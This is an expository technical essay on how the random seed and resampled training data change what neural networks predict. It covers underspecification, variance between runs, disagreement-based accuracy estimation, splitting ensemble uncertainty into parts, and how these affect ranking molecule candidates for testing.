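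Networks with similar accuracy can also label individual pictures differently. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and places, the networks' accuracies stayed close together, but two of them gave different labels to about half of the pictures, compared with about a quarter of the ordinary ImageNet pictures from the same classes.

The second group of image classifiers was 30 networks fine-tuned from Big Transfer (BiT), a network pretrained on a far larger collection of images. They reached 86.2% accuracy on ordinary images, again within about 0.1 points of each other. They disagreed with each other less than the ResNets did, but their accuracy still varied more on corrupted images than on ordinary ones.

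D'Amour and colleagues compared ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease from retinal scans. The networks performed about equally on scans from camera types in the training data, but their performance varied more on scans from a type absent from it. The paper shows this variation only in a plot, and ten networks give only a rough estimate of its size.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks on hospital records to predict acute kidney injury. Both physiological measurements and traces of hospital routine, such as the time of day and which blood tests doctors order together, can help predict the outcome. When the researchers altered the times and the set of tests, performance varied more between networks than it had on the unaltered records. The 15 networks combined five seeds with three types of recurrent cell, so differences in architecture may account for part of the spread.

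Their genetics example most resembles the one about cows and camels. Neighbouring gene variants tend to occur together, so a model can use any one of a cluster to predict a trait. Models that used different variants performed about equally well in the population the training data came from, but their performance differed more in populations where the variants occur together less regularly.

A stress test is useful only if it resembles the shift the network will encounter. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) alters chest X-rays to imitate a different scanner or a patient of the other sex, and compares the change in performance with the change on real X-rays. For scanners, performance moved in the same direction on altered and real X-rays for every combination of network and shift. For recorded sex, the directions matched in 83% of cases, and the errors were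 smaller than those of conventional stress tests. Across all runs and settings, the predicted and real changes had a correlation of 0.95.

### The case that variance between runs is harmless

Jordan is less worried about differences between seeds. The first version of his 2023 paper, *Calibrated Chaos*, describes variance between runs as "harmless and inevitable" in its subtitle. The current version, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, reports the experiment with 60,000 networks, in which seeds that did well on one half of the test images did no better than other seeds on the other half.

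The argument starts from individual pictures. Let εᵢ be the share of refits that get picture i wrong. If a refit's error on one picture is unrelated to its errors on the others, the variance of test error across refits is

(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ),

where n is the number of test pictures. For example, 36.2% of the refits classified one CIFAR-10 picture correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. Independence predicts that 21.97% would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Over the whole test set, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, very close to the observed 0.149.

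Variance above the formula's value comes from errors that occur together, which make one network better than another on new pictures. Jordan uses this excess to estimate how much accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of test pictures. The estimated standard deviation was 0.033 points after long training but 0.52 points after four passes through the training data, so the conclusion that accuracy varies little doesn't apply to networks trained only briefly.

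The "inevitable" half of the argument depends on a kind of calibration across refits. Suppose 80% of refits label each picture in some group "cat", and 80% of the pictures in that group really do show cats. With two classes, the cats have an error rate of 20% and the others an error rate of 80%, so the group's average error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The variance of the error on each picture is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, exactly half as much. The same ratio holds for every share, so a test set of n pictures has a variance of about

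average error / (2n).

A training procedure that is calibrated in this way and makes any errors must therefore vary from run to run. With an average error of 5%, the standard deviation of test accuracy across runs is 0.16 points on 10,000 pictures and 0.7 points on 500, even if every refit would be equally accurate on unlimited data. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it explained 99.6% of the variation in spread across tasks.

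The evidence is strong for ordinary test sets, but "harmless" refers to overall accuracy. Individual predictions still change, which matters if they determine what happens to a person. Two networks trained for 128 passes from different seeds disagreed on the labels of 5.19% of the pictures. Multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001 changed almost as many labels, 5.14%.

Some fine-tuning procedures also produce real differences in quality between runs. Jordan fine-tuned two versions of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller version, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 with unlimited test data. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the spread came from real differences between runs, and trying several seeds made sense.

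Newer language models can show the same problem. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model repeatedly, changing only the seed, and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually report for a benchmark. Independent errors could not produce that much variation, because the sum in Jordan's formula cannot exceed the ordinary sampling variance. The refits therefore seem to differ in quality, although the test did not involve a shift.

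Seed variation also affects claims that one method beats another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) simulated comparisons between medical-imaging models and added seed variation at the levels found in earlier studies. With this variation added, a new model needed a larger lead to support a claim that it was better.

### What changes on shifted data

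Jordan found that the seed matters more after a shift. He trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet, with an average accuracy of 71.0%, and estimated the real spread in their accuracy on five image collections.

| Test images | Relation to the training images | Standard deviation between seeds, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | Same source | 0.034 |
| ImageNetV2 | New pictures collected in the same way | 0.071 |
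| ObjectNet | Unusual positions and places | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | Drawings, sculptures and other renditions | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 0.257 |

The variance on sketches is about 57 times the variance on the validation set, but it is still modest in absolute terms. Among 50 refits, we would expect some pair to differ in accuracy on sketches by just over 1 point. D'Amour and colleagues found a far larger spread on pixelated images, so neither result gives a general figure for how much seeds matter under shift.

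A developer can't find the best seed for sketches by looking at other tests, and a network that passes one stress test may have no advantage on the next. Differences between networks on the validation set explained less than 1% of their differences on any shifted collection. The only closer relationship was between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain sketch-like pictures, and the figure there was 14%.

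The cows and camels example shows how such differences can arise. A network that is wrong about one cow on sand is wrong about all of them, so a larger test set doesn't average its errors away. If half of all seeds produce networks that rely on shape and the other half produce networks that rely on background, the shape networks score 100% after the shift and the background networks score 50%, whether the test has 100 pictures or a million.

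Jordan cites a similar theory for logistic regression, in which the starting weights affect predictions more for inputs outside the range of the training data. He calls the cause unknown in the main text, but claims in the appendix that the larger spread on sketches shows the theory holds for neural networks. The theory predicts this larger spread, but other causes could also produce it.

Tools that estimate a model's uncertainty can also be sensitive to the seed. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal features to predict whether its answer is correct. Variation between seeds grew with the size of the shift. For one probe tested on a different kind of task, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.10 for its score on a single data set and 0.05 for its average score on three. The general decline in performance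 under shift was similar for every seed, so this variation affects comparisons between probes more than the finding that they get worse.

### Estimating error from two runs

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks and found that the share of test pictures on which a pair disagreed was close to the error rate of a single network. Measuring this disagreement requires no labels. The match is surprising when both networks are trained on the same data, since they could easily have made the same mistakes and never disagreed.

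The table gives averages for 18-layer networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures.

| What differs between the two networks | Error rate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training pictures | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training pictures | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training pictures and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Disagreement between networks that differ only in their seed underestimates the error rate by about 3 points here. Across the hyperparameter settings that Jiang and colleagues tried, the true error rate was typically up to 1.3 times the disagreement between networks trained on the same data.

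Their explanation, like Jordan's, relies on calibration across refits. In the earlier group of pictures that 80% of refits label "cat", two refits disagree when only one of them labels a picture "cat", which happens with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If 80% of the pictures show cats, the average error is also 0.32. If every group is calibrated in this way, disagreement equals error over the whole test set. Jiang and colleagues also prove this for more than two classes, and show that the difference between disagreement and error can't exceed a measure of calibration error averaged over the classes.

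A shift can break the equality by changing how many pictures in the group show cats.

| Share of refits that label the pictures "cat" | Share that show cats | Disagreement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 32% | 32% |
| 80% | 50% | 32% | 50% |
| 100% | 60% | 0% | 40% |

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that checking for such a change would require labels, which the method is meant to avoid. Kirsch and Gal (2022) found in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an error estimate would be most useful.

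Even with perfect calibration, the theorem applies only to the average over many pairs of refits. In the cow example, if equal numbers of seeds favour each feature, average disagreement and average error after the shift are both 25%, but any one pair disagrees on either none of the pictures or half of them. If both networks rely on the background, they never disagree, but each is wrong on half the pictures. Jiang and colleagues found that single pairs usually came close to the average on real images, but they could not fully explain why.

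Their tests under shift had mixed results. They trained networks on one style of image from PACS, which has seven classes of object in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and tested them on the other styles. For pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error except from photographs to cartoons or sketches, and from sketches to photographs. The match was often worse for networks that started from random weights. One might have expected it to be worse for pretrained networks, since they share a starting point and could have made the same mistakes.

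One way to measure disagreement without training a second model is to compare two copies of the same trained model stored at different numerical precision. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) found that this adds little for small language models. In one comparison, the disagreement score had a rank correlation of 0.832 with the entropy of the model's own probabilities, which already measures its uncertainty. Both copies come from the same training run, so this result doesn't rule out that separately trained models would add more.

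### Agreement-on-the-line

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) use agreement without requiring it to equal accuracy. Their method builds on the close relationship between models' accuracy on ordinary and shifted data, which Abe and colleagues also used to judge ensembles. On many shifts, the two accuracies fall nearly on a straight line when plotted against each other. The line can be used to predict a new model's accuracy after the shift from its ordinary accuracy, but drawing it requires labelled examples from the shifted data.

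Baek and colleagues plotted the agreement between pairs of networks, with ordinary data on one axis and shifted data on the other. When accuracies plotted this way formed a line, the agreements did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept, even for pairs with different architectures. A developer can therefore fit the line to agreements, which need no labels, and use it to predict accuracy on the shifted data.

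The lines are straight after a probit transformation, which converts a percentage into the point on a standard normal curve that has that percentage below it. For ImageNetV2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. A network with an ordinary accuracy of 80% has a probit value of 0.842, so the agreement line gives 0.972 × 0.842 − 0.274 = 0.544, or 70.7%. The line fitted to true accuracies has a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, and gives 68.7%, so the agreement line's estimate is 2 points too high.

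The table shows how closely the points followed a line on several shifts. An R² of 1 means that they lay exactly on it.

| Shift | R², accuracy | R², agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, new pictures | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| ImageNetV2, new pictures | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.738 | 0.424 |
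| Cancer tissue (Camelyon17) | 0.263 | 0.226 |

Baek and colleagues report average errors of at most 2 points on shifts where the linear trends hold. On iWildCam and Camelyon17 the agreements are scattered, so a developer can tell without any labels that the estimate may be poor. The method was less accurate on such shifts but still beat the alternatives it was tested against.

Camelyon17 is also a case of underspecification. Networks with the same accuracy on ordinary tissue images had widely different accuracies after the shift, so no single line could relate the two. Estimating accuracy from agreement therefore works best where networks that tie on the ordinary test also have similar accuracy after the shift. Agreement can still rank models when it can't estimate their accuracy. In *ODP-Bench*, it ranked models better on RxRx1 than on ImageNet-R, despite much worse calibration on RxRx1.

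Baek and colleagues observed the matching lines in neural networks but not in other kinds of model, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers. They also accept that no method can estimate accuracy on every shift from unlabelled data without further assumptions. In the cow example, if the background gives a much stronger signal than shape, every refit relies on the background. The refits then agree on nearly all the shifted pictures, while their accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

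## Random seeds compared with resampled data

Researchers often interpret disagreement between refits about an input as epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data there is. For instance, the next toss of a fair coin is still 50:50 after a million recorded tosses.

Disagreement among refits with different seeds measures how much a prediction depends on chance events during training, while disagreement among refits on resampled data measures how much it depends on which records happened to be in the training set.

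### Mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. For two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 0.5, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.693. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms.

The usual measure of disagreement is the mutual information between the label and the choice of refit. It equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions:

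I = H(average of p) − average of H(p).

Suppose five refits classify the same picture.

| Refit | Probability of "cat" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.199 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| Average | 0.618 | 0.162 |

The average prediction, 0.618, has an entropy of 0.665. The mutual information is therefore 0.665 − 0.162 = 0.503 nats, about three quarters of the ensemble's total uncertainty.

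If all five refits had returned 0.618, the average prediction would be the same, but the mutual information would be zero, so all the uncertainty would count as aleatoric. Five refits that all return 0.98 also have zero mutual information, even if the picture shows a dog.

The same difference in probability between refits produces more mutual information near 0 or 1. Two refits that predict 0.49 and 0.51 have a mutual information of 0.0002 nats, while two that predict 0.97 and 0.99 have 0.0027, about 13 times as much. For small differences between refits, mutual information is roughly the variance of p divided by 2p(1 − p). Jain and Bates argue that this matches the idea of epistemic uncertainty, because if the outcome is nearly certain but the predictions vary, more data should settle the question.

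### Estimating mutual information with the bootstrap

In its Bayesian form, mutual information averages over the posterior, the probability distribution of a model's weights given the training data. The posterior of a large network is very hard to compute, so Jain and Bates use refits instead. They draw a random weight for every training record, train a network on the weighted records, and repeat this B times. They then calculate the mutual information of the B predictions.

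The record weights come from a Dirichlet distribution under which every set of positive weights with the same total is equally likely. They can be drawn by taking an independent exponential random number for each record and dividing each number by the sum. If the weights are rescaled to average 1, about 10% of the records in a large data set get a weight below 0.1 and 5% get a weight above 3. No record gets a weight of zero, as some do in an ordinary bootstrap sample. Jain and Bates hypothesized that networks would learn more from data weighted this way than from an ordinary bootstrap sample.

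The ratio of the Bayesian mutual information to the bootstrap estimate provably tends to 1 as the number of records n grows. Both shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n. In a simulation with a two-parameter logistic regression, 100 reweighted fits gave nearly the same uncertainty as 100 samples from the posterior.

The proof rests on 12 assumptions. The most demanding are that some setting of the network's weights gives exactly the true class probabilities, that the data are enough to identify this setting as n grows, and that training comes very close to the best fit for each set of record weights. Jain and Bates accept that the first two look tenuous for deep networks. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights without changing any prediction, so the data can't be used to identify a single setting.

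The seed also hardly matters under these assumptions, because if the data determine one best setting and training always finds it, every seed leads to practically the same network. Nearly all the spread then comes from the reweighting. Jain and Bates find in their experiments that seeds matter most, a case the proof doesn't cover. The proof therefore can't establish that the spread of an ordinary deep ensemble approximates the Bayesian quantity.

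### Every seed on every resample

A crossed design can separate disagreement caused by the random seed from disagreement caused by the training data. A developer draws several resampled or reweighted data sets and trains one network for each combination of data set and seed. The table shows nine invented predictions for one picture.

| Probability of "cat" | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average over seeds |
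|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Resample B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Resample C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Average over resamples | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Averaging along a row removes variation between seeds and keeps the effect of that row's data. Jain and Bates use these row averages to split the mutual information into two parts:

- The seed part is the mutual information within each row, averaged over the rows. Here it is 0.659 − 0.558 = 0.101 nats, where 0.659 is the average entropy of the row averages and 0.558 is the average entropy of the nine predictions.
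- The resampling part is the entropy of the overall average minus the average entropy of the row averages. Here it is 0.673 − 0.659 = 0.014 nats.

The two parts add up to 0.115 nats, the mutual information of all nine predictions.

Averaging down the columns first, over resamples, gives a very different split. Every column averages 0.6, so the seed part is zero and the resampling part is the full 0.115. The column averages are equal because no seed gives consistently high or low predictions. Seed 1, for example, gives the highest prediction on resample A and the lowest on resample C. This interaction between seed and data belongs to neither source alone, but the calculation assigns it to whichever source is averaged over first.

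The interaction between seed and data is probably large in real networks. In Jordan's experiment, a tiny change to one starting weight changed almost as many predicted labels as a new seed did, and a small change to the training data could plausibly have a similar effect. If so, a developer who keeps the seed fixed and resamples the data will mostly see training randomness and overestimate how much the predictions depend on the data.

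If seeds act independently on each resample, averaging over S seeds still leaves 1/S of their variance, which inflates the estimated variance from resampling. In the table, chance variation between three seeds would typically produce larger differences between the row averages than those shown, so the nine predictions give no evidence that the choice of data matters for this picture.

### Results on four data sets

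For each of three data sets, Jain and Bates trained ten networks on each of ten reweighted versions of the data and another ten on the original data, 110 in all. For ImageNet, with pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, they trained four networks on each of four reweighted versions and another four on the original data, 20 in all. They calculated both parts for every test input and fitted a straight line through zero to predict the resampling part from the seed part. A slope of 0.21 means the resampling part was about a fifth of the seed part.

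| Data set | Model | Slope, resampling part on seed part | Slope, deep ensemble on seed part | Rank correlation, deep ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18-layer network trained from random weights | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 18-layer network trained from random weights | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| ISIC (900 pictures of skin lesions) | Small new network on fixed, pretrained features | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
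| AG News (120,000 articles) | Pretrained language model, fine-tuned | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The seed part was larger on all four data sets. The difference is probably even greater than these slopes show, because Jain and Bates estimated both parts with plain averages over a few networks. Even if reweighting had no effect, the seed variation left in those averages would produce a slope of roughly 0.1 with ten seeds and 0.25 with four. These values are about half the slopes for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

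Subtracting these amounts leaves slopes of about 0.11 for CIFAR-10, 0.25 for ImageNet, 0.45 for ISIC and 0.32 for AG News. The two highest slopes are for the tasks that started from pretrained models, where the seed sets fewer of the starting weights. ISIC also has by far the fewest training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

The last two columns describe the deep ensemble trained on the original data. Its mutual information was close in size to the seed part and ranked the test inputs in much the same order. Deep ensembles therefore capture the spread due to random seeds, which is the larger part, but omit the smaller part due to resampling the data.

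Jain and Bates suggest that a developer who wants less uncertain predictions may gain more from a bigger ensemble than from more data. A bigger ensemble makes the average prediction depend less on which seeds were used, but it can't correct an error that occurs with every seed, whereas new data sometimes can.

Jain and Bates also tried a method that takes less compute because it needs no refits. Starting from one trained digit classifier, they used influence functions, which estimate how a trained model's weights would change if some training records counted for more or less. The mutual information across 100 of these approximate refits was about a tenth of an estimate from dropout. They suspect it was so low because all the approximate refits started from the same trained network, which leaves out the variation between seeds.

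### Why seeds lead to different functions

Changing the random seed doesn't always change the fitted model. In ordinary linear regression, the loss has a single minimum, so training reaches the same line from every starting point. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) uses this case as a simple test, which seed-only ensembles fail. With ten noisy measurements, the slope of the line is uncertain, and bootstrap refits would give a range of slopes that reflects this, but training from a thousand different seeds would give the same slope every time.

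A neural network's loss has many low regions. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still uses Fort and colleagues' account to explain the success of deep ensembles. In that account, networks trained from different seeds settle in separate low regions with barriers of high loss between them. Methods that describe the uncertainty around one trained network, such as the Laplace approximation, explore only one region. This fits Hepburn and colleagues' finding that networks from the same region more often give the same wrong answer.

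Two networks can be in separate low-loss regions of weight space and still make the same predictions. For example, a network that computes w₁w₂x can fit y = x perfectly with weights (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The point halfway between them, (0, 0), fits badly, so a barrier separates the two solutions, but their predictions are identical for every x. Different seeds produce useful disagreement only if different functions can fit the training data, as when a cow's shape and its background predict the label equally well.

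### When resampling hurts and when it helps

An ensemble's Brier score equals its members' average score minus the variance of their predictions, so resampling helps only if it raises the variance more than it raises the average score. Suppose networks trained on the full data have an average score of 0.25 and a variance of 0.06, which gives an ensemble score of 0.19. If resampling raises the variance to 0.09 but the average score to 0.29, the ensemble's score is 0.20, which is slightly worse.

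The records that a bootstrap sample omits can't fully explain the extra error. In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) adjusted for the share of distinct records and still found that bootstrapped ensembles had no advantage over simpler baselines.

Jain and Bates' accuracy figures support the same conclusion, because their reweighting keeps every record. Each ensemble in the table consists of networks with different seeds trained on one version of the data.

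| Accuracy | One network, original data | One network, reweighted data | Ensemble, original data | Ensemble, reweighted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83% | 80% | 89% | 88% |
| ImageNet | 55% | 51% | 59% | 55% |
| AG News | 94% | 93% | 94% | 93% |

Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size even when none is zero. For estimating a simple average, n records with these random weights give only about as much precision as n/2 equally weighted records, and so does an ordinary bootstrap sample of size n. It is unclear whether this explains the loss of accuracy in deep networks, since they can fit nearly every training example regardless of its weight. The figures also don't cover ensembles of networks trained on different reweighted data sets, which might recover some of the lost accuracy.

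Dwaracherla and colleagues, then at DeepMind, argue that the test by Nixon and colleagues was too narrow to rule out a benefit from resampling. The test used small ensembles and data with little noise, and it scored predictions one input at a time. But a decision may depend on several predictions. For instance, someone choosing between two treatments needs to know whether errors in the two predicted effects would tend to go in the same direction.

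One study compared ensembles with and without prior functions and bootstrapping. A prior function is a random function that is added to each member and stays fixed throughout training. The trained part of the network compensates for it where there are data, but elsewhere the random functions differ, so the members' predictions differ too. For bootstrapping, the study's regression analysis added random noise to the labels instead of resampling the records.

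In linear regression, an infinitely large ensemble with both additions can match the exact Bayesian posterior, provided the developer knows how noisy the labels are at each input. Without bootstrapping, an ensemble whose average is correct still differs from the posterior by an expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, of at least

½ Σᵢ ln( (1 + Tγ̄) / (1 + Tγᵢ) ),

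where T is the number of records, γᵢ is the signal-to-noise ratio in direction i of the input space, and γ̄ is the average of these ratios. With 100 records and two directions whose ratios are both 1, the bound is zero. If the ratios are 1.9 and 0.1, it is 0.79 nats. A prior function gives every direction the same initial uncertainty, but the data reduce that uncertainty much faster where there is little noise, and no single setting can match both directions.

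Dwaracherla and colleagues report that adding prior functions and bootstrapping to ensembles improved neural-network classifiers on synthetic data and on CIFAR-10. They found that bootstrapping adds little when the signal-to-noise ratio is about the same across inputs and the prior functions are well tuned. Image collections with clean labels are close to that case, which may be why resampling rarely helps on them. In chemistry, however, bagging has outperformed deep ensembles.

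### Wider networks disagree less

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove that the spread of refits depends on the size of the network in a simplified kind of network called a random-feature model. If the spread measured a lack of data, it should depend on the data and not on the network's size. In a random-feature model, the hidden units have fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. With more hidden units than training records, each model can fit the training data exactly.

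Dern and colleagues show that the average of infinitely many such models equals the prediction of a single, infinitely wide one. The variance of the members around their average therefore equals the expected squared difference between one member and the infinitely wide model. So the spread estimates how much a prediction would change if the model became much wider while the data stayed the same.

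In one special case, the spread also has a Bayesian meaning. If the random features follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance at an input x is

r²(x) × C / (D − N − 1),

where r²(x) is the uncertainty of a standard Bayesian model (a Gaussian process) at x, C depends only on the training data, D is the number of hidden units and N is the number of records. The spread then ranks inputs by their Bayesian uncertainty, but its size still depends on the width. With six records, going from 200 hidden units to 2,000 raises D − N − 1 from 193 to 1,993, so the variance falls to about a tenth without a single new record.

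For other features, even the ranking can change. Dern and colleagues plotted both quantities for a model with 200 ReLU units and six training points, and the quantities differed substantially from one input to another.

The theory leaves out an important part of deep learning: real networks learn their hidden weights, and different seeds can lead them to rely on different features. Still, Dern and colleagues found similar patterns in trained networks that predict house prices. Ensembles of sufficiently wide networks made predictions close to those of one very large network, and had about the same error as a single network with as many weights as the whole ensemble. Abe and colleagues had already found the same kind of match on images, and the theory was meant to explain that finding.

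Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers another way to understand the effect of width. He divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, varying the group size from one network to 12. He then averaged the predictions within each group and measured the mutual information between groups. On pictures of house numbers, which none of the networks had trained on, the mutual information shrank as the groups got larger. It also became slightly worse at separating house numbers from ordinary test pictures.

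The networks were the same throughout, so their total disagreement did not change. With larger groups, more of that disagreement was between networks in the same group, where averaging hid it. If the networks' predictions vary independently, the variance between averages of 12 is a twelfth of the variance between single networks.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may act like one of these groups, averaging over many internal parts that disagree. He trained ensembles of ten small digit classifiers at several widths. The wider ones had lower mutual information on digits, on pictures of clothing and on house numbers, although accuracy hardly changed. He then looked for disagreement inside one of the widest networks by selecting ten subsets of its weights that each still classified the training digits well. These ten sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks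 of the same width.

The result is consistent with internal averaging but, as Kirsch acknowledges, doesn't prove it, because the search was designed to favour sub-networks that differed. A related method gave mixed results in pretrained photograph classifiers.

Lower mutual information values aren't necessarily less useful for ranking inputs. Among Kirsch's digit classifiers, ensembles of wider networks were slightly better at telling clothing from digits. But the values aren't comparable between networks of different widths. If a developer refers pictures to a person whenever mutual information exceeds 0.1 nats, that threshold might work for a narrow network but refer almost nothing after a switch to a wider one.

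### Errors that every refit shares

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, divide a prediction's error into label noise, variance between refits, and bias, which is the difference between the average refit and the truth. Uncertainty about the truth includes the bias, but the spread of the refits measures only the variance, whatever the size of the network.

Bias can even be mistaken for noise. Regression networks often predict a mean and a variance, which is supposed to capture aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the true mean at some input is 1.0, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and every refit predicts a mean of 0.4. Training pushes the predicted variance towards 0.1² + 0.6² = 0.37, a standard deviation of about 0.61. Because the refits all agree, the estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero, while the estimated standard deviation of the noise is about six times too large.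 A developer who trusted these figures would conclude that more data could not help.

Jiménez and colleagues produced this error with a deep ensemble on artificial data from the curve sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)), which goes through more than seven full waves between x = 0 and x = 0.4 and then flattens out. The noise has a standard deviation of x², so it is tiny where the curve is hardest to learn. The ensemble missed the true curve in that region, yet its members' predictions largely agreed, and its noise estimate included much of the error. A large enough network could represent the curve, so the bias came from training, particularly regularization.

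Because the data were artificial, they could also measure the variance directly by drawing fresh data sets from the true curve. They drew 20 and trained ten networks on each, using different random seeds. An ensemble of the ten networks trained on one data set captured only the variance due to training. The other methods they tested also gave estimates below the total variance of the 200 networks.

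Bootstrapped ensembles also fell short, although resampling is meant to capture the uncertainty that changing random seeds misses. One reason is that a bootstrap sample can only repeat records already in the data. In the earlier example where every refit calls a cow on sand a camel, no resample would contain a cow on sand, so the refits would still agree and the mutual information would stay close to zero.

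Researchers can't draw fresh data sets at will when they work with real data, so Jiménez and colleagues suggest splitting the records into separate parts and training networks with several seeds on each part. This avoids repeated records, but with 20 parts each network trains on only a twentieth of the data, so the method probably overstates the variance of networks trained on all of it.

For safety-critical uses, they recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, with held-out labelled data or expert knowledge. The held-out data have to include the conditions in which the model will be used, because a test set in which every cow stands on grass would not reveal the bias.

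## Choosing which molecules to test

A drug-discovery lab may have thousands of candidate molecules and enough money to make ten. It can train a model on molecules that chemists have already measured, score the candidates and make the ten with the highest scores. Refitting the model can change almost all of the ten choices, even if the scores change only slightly. If every refit shares an error, however, the lab will make the same mistake whichever refit it uses.

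### How small score changes reverse ranks

Suppose the scores of two candidates differ by d on average over many refits. Each score varies between refits with standard deviation s, and the two errors have correlation r. The difference between the scores then has mean d and variance s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r). If the errors are normal, a refit puts the lower-scoring candidate first with probability

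Φ( −d / (s√(2(1 − r))) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The table shows this probability for two candidates with average scores of 0.72 and 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

| | Unrelated errors (r = 0) | Closely related errors (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| One refit | 39% | 19% |
| Average of five refits | 26% | 2% |

Errors on two molecules with similar structures are likely to be closely related, because a refit that overrates one probably overrates the other too.

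Averaging five independent refits divides the standard deviation s by √5, but this hardly helps to rank candidates that are nearly tied. If two candidates are 0.001 apart and their errors are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, a single refit reverses their order 49% of the time and an average of five reverses it 47%.

Stable scores don't guarantee a stable ranking, as Liang, Soloff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems*. They drew random samples of 1,000 Netflix customers and, for each, listed the 20 films with the highest average ratings, adjusted slightly for films with few ratings. Removing a single customer changed the list 12% of the time on average, and 85% of the time in the least stable sample.

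The inflated top-k makes a list more stable by adding items whose scores are too close to the cut-off to rule out. It returned 21.2 films on average, and in more than 99% of cases the old and new lists shared at least 20 films after one customer was removed. A bootstrap sample omits more than a third of the records instead of one, so a list might have to be much longer to stay stable across bootstrapped refits.

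### The optimizer's curse

A top score is also likely to be too high. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) show that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. This happens because the chosen option tends to be one that was overestimated by chance.

Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good, each with an average score of 0.70 over many refits, and each refit adds an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each candidate's score. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.2, so the top candidate in one refit scores about 0.70 + 3.2 × 0.05 = 0.86. In the next refit, its expected score is 0.70 and its chance of ranking first again is 1 in 1,000.

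Real differences between the options reduce the problem. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the original paper, give figures for three options at different spacings. (A simulation error had made the original overestimates too small, at 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1.)

| Gap between true values, in standard deviations of the error | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of choosing the best option |
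|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment of the estimates. If the candidates' true scores average 0.70, and both the true scores and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the adjustment halves each estimate's distance from 0.70, so 0.86 becomes 0.78. When all the estimates are equally noisy, their order doesn't change, so the lab still makes the same ten molecules but has more realistic expectations of them.

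### Churn between equally accurate models

Developers who update a model want to know how many of its answers will change. In 2016, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate*, introduced churn as a measure of this. With two classes, two models disagree on an example exactly when one of them is wrong, so

churn = e₁ + e₂ − 2b,

where e₁ and e₂ are the models' error rates and b is the share of examples that both get wrong.

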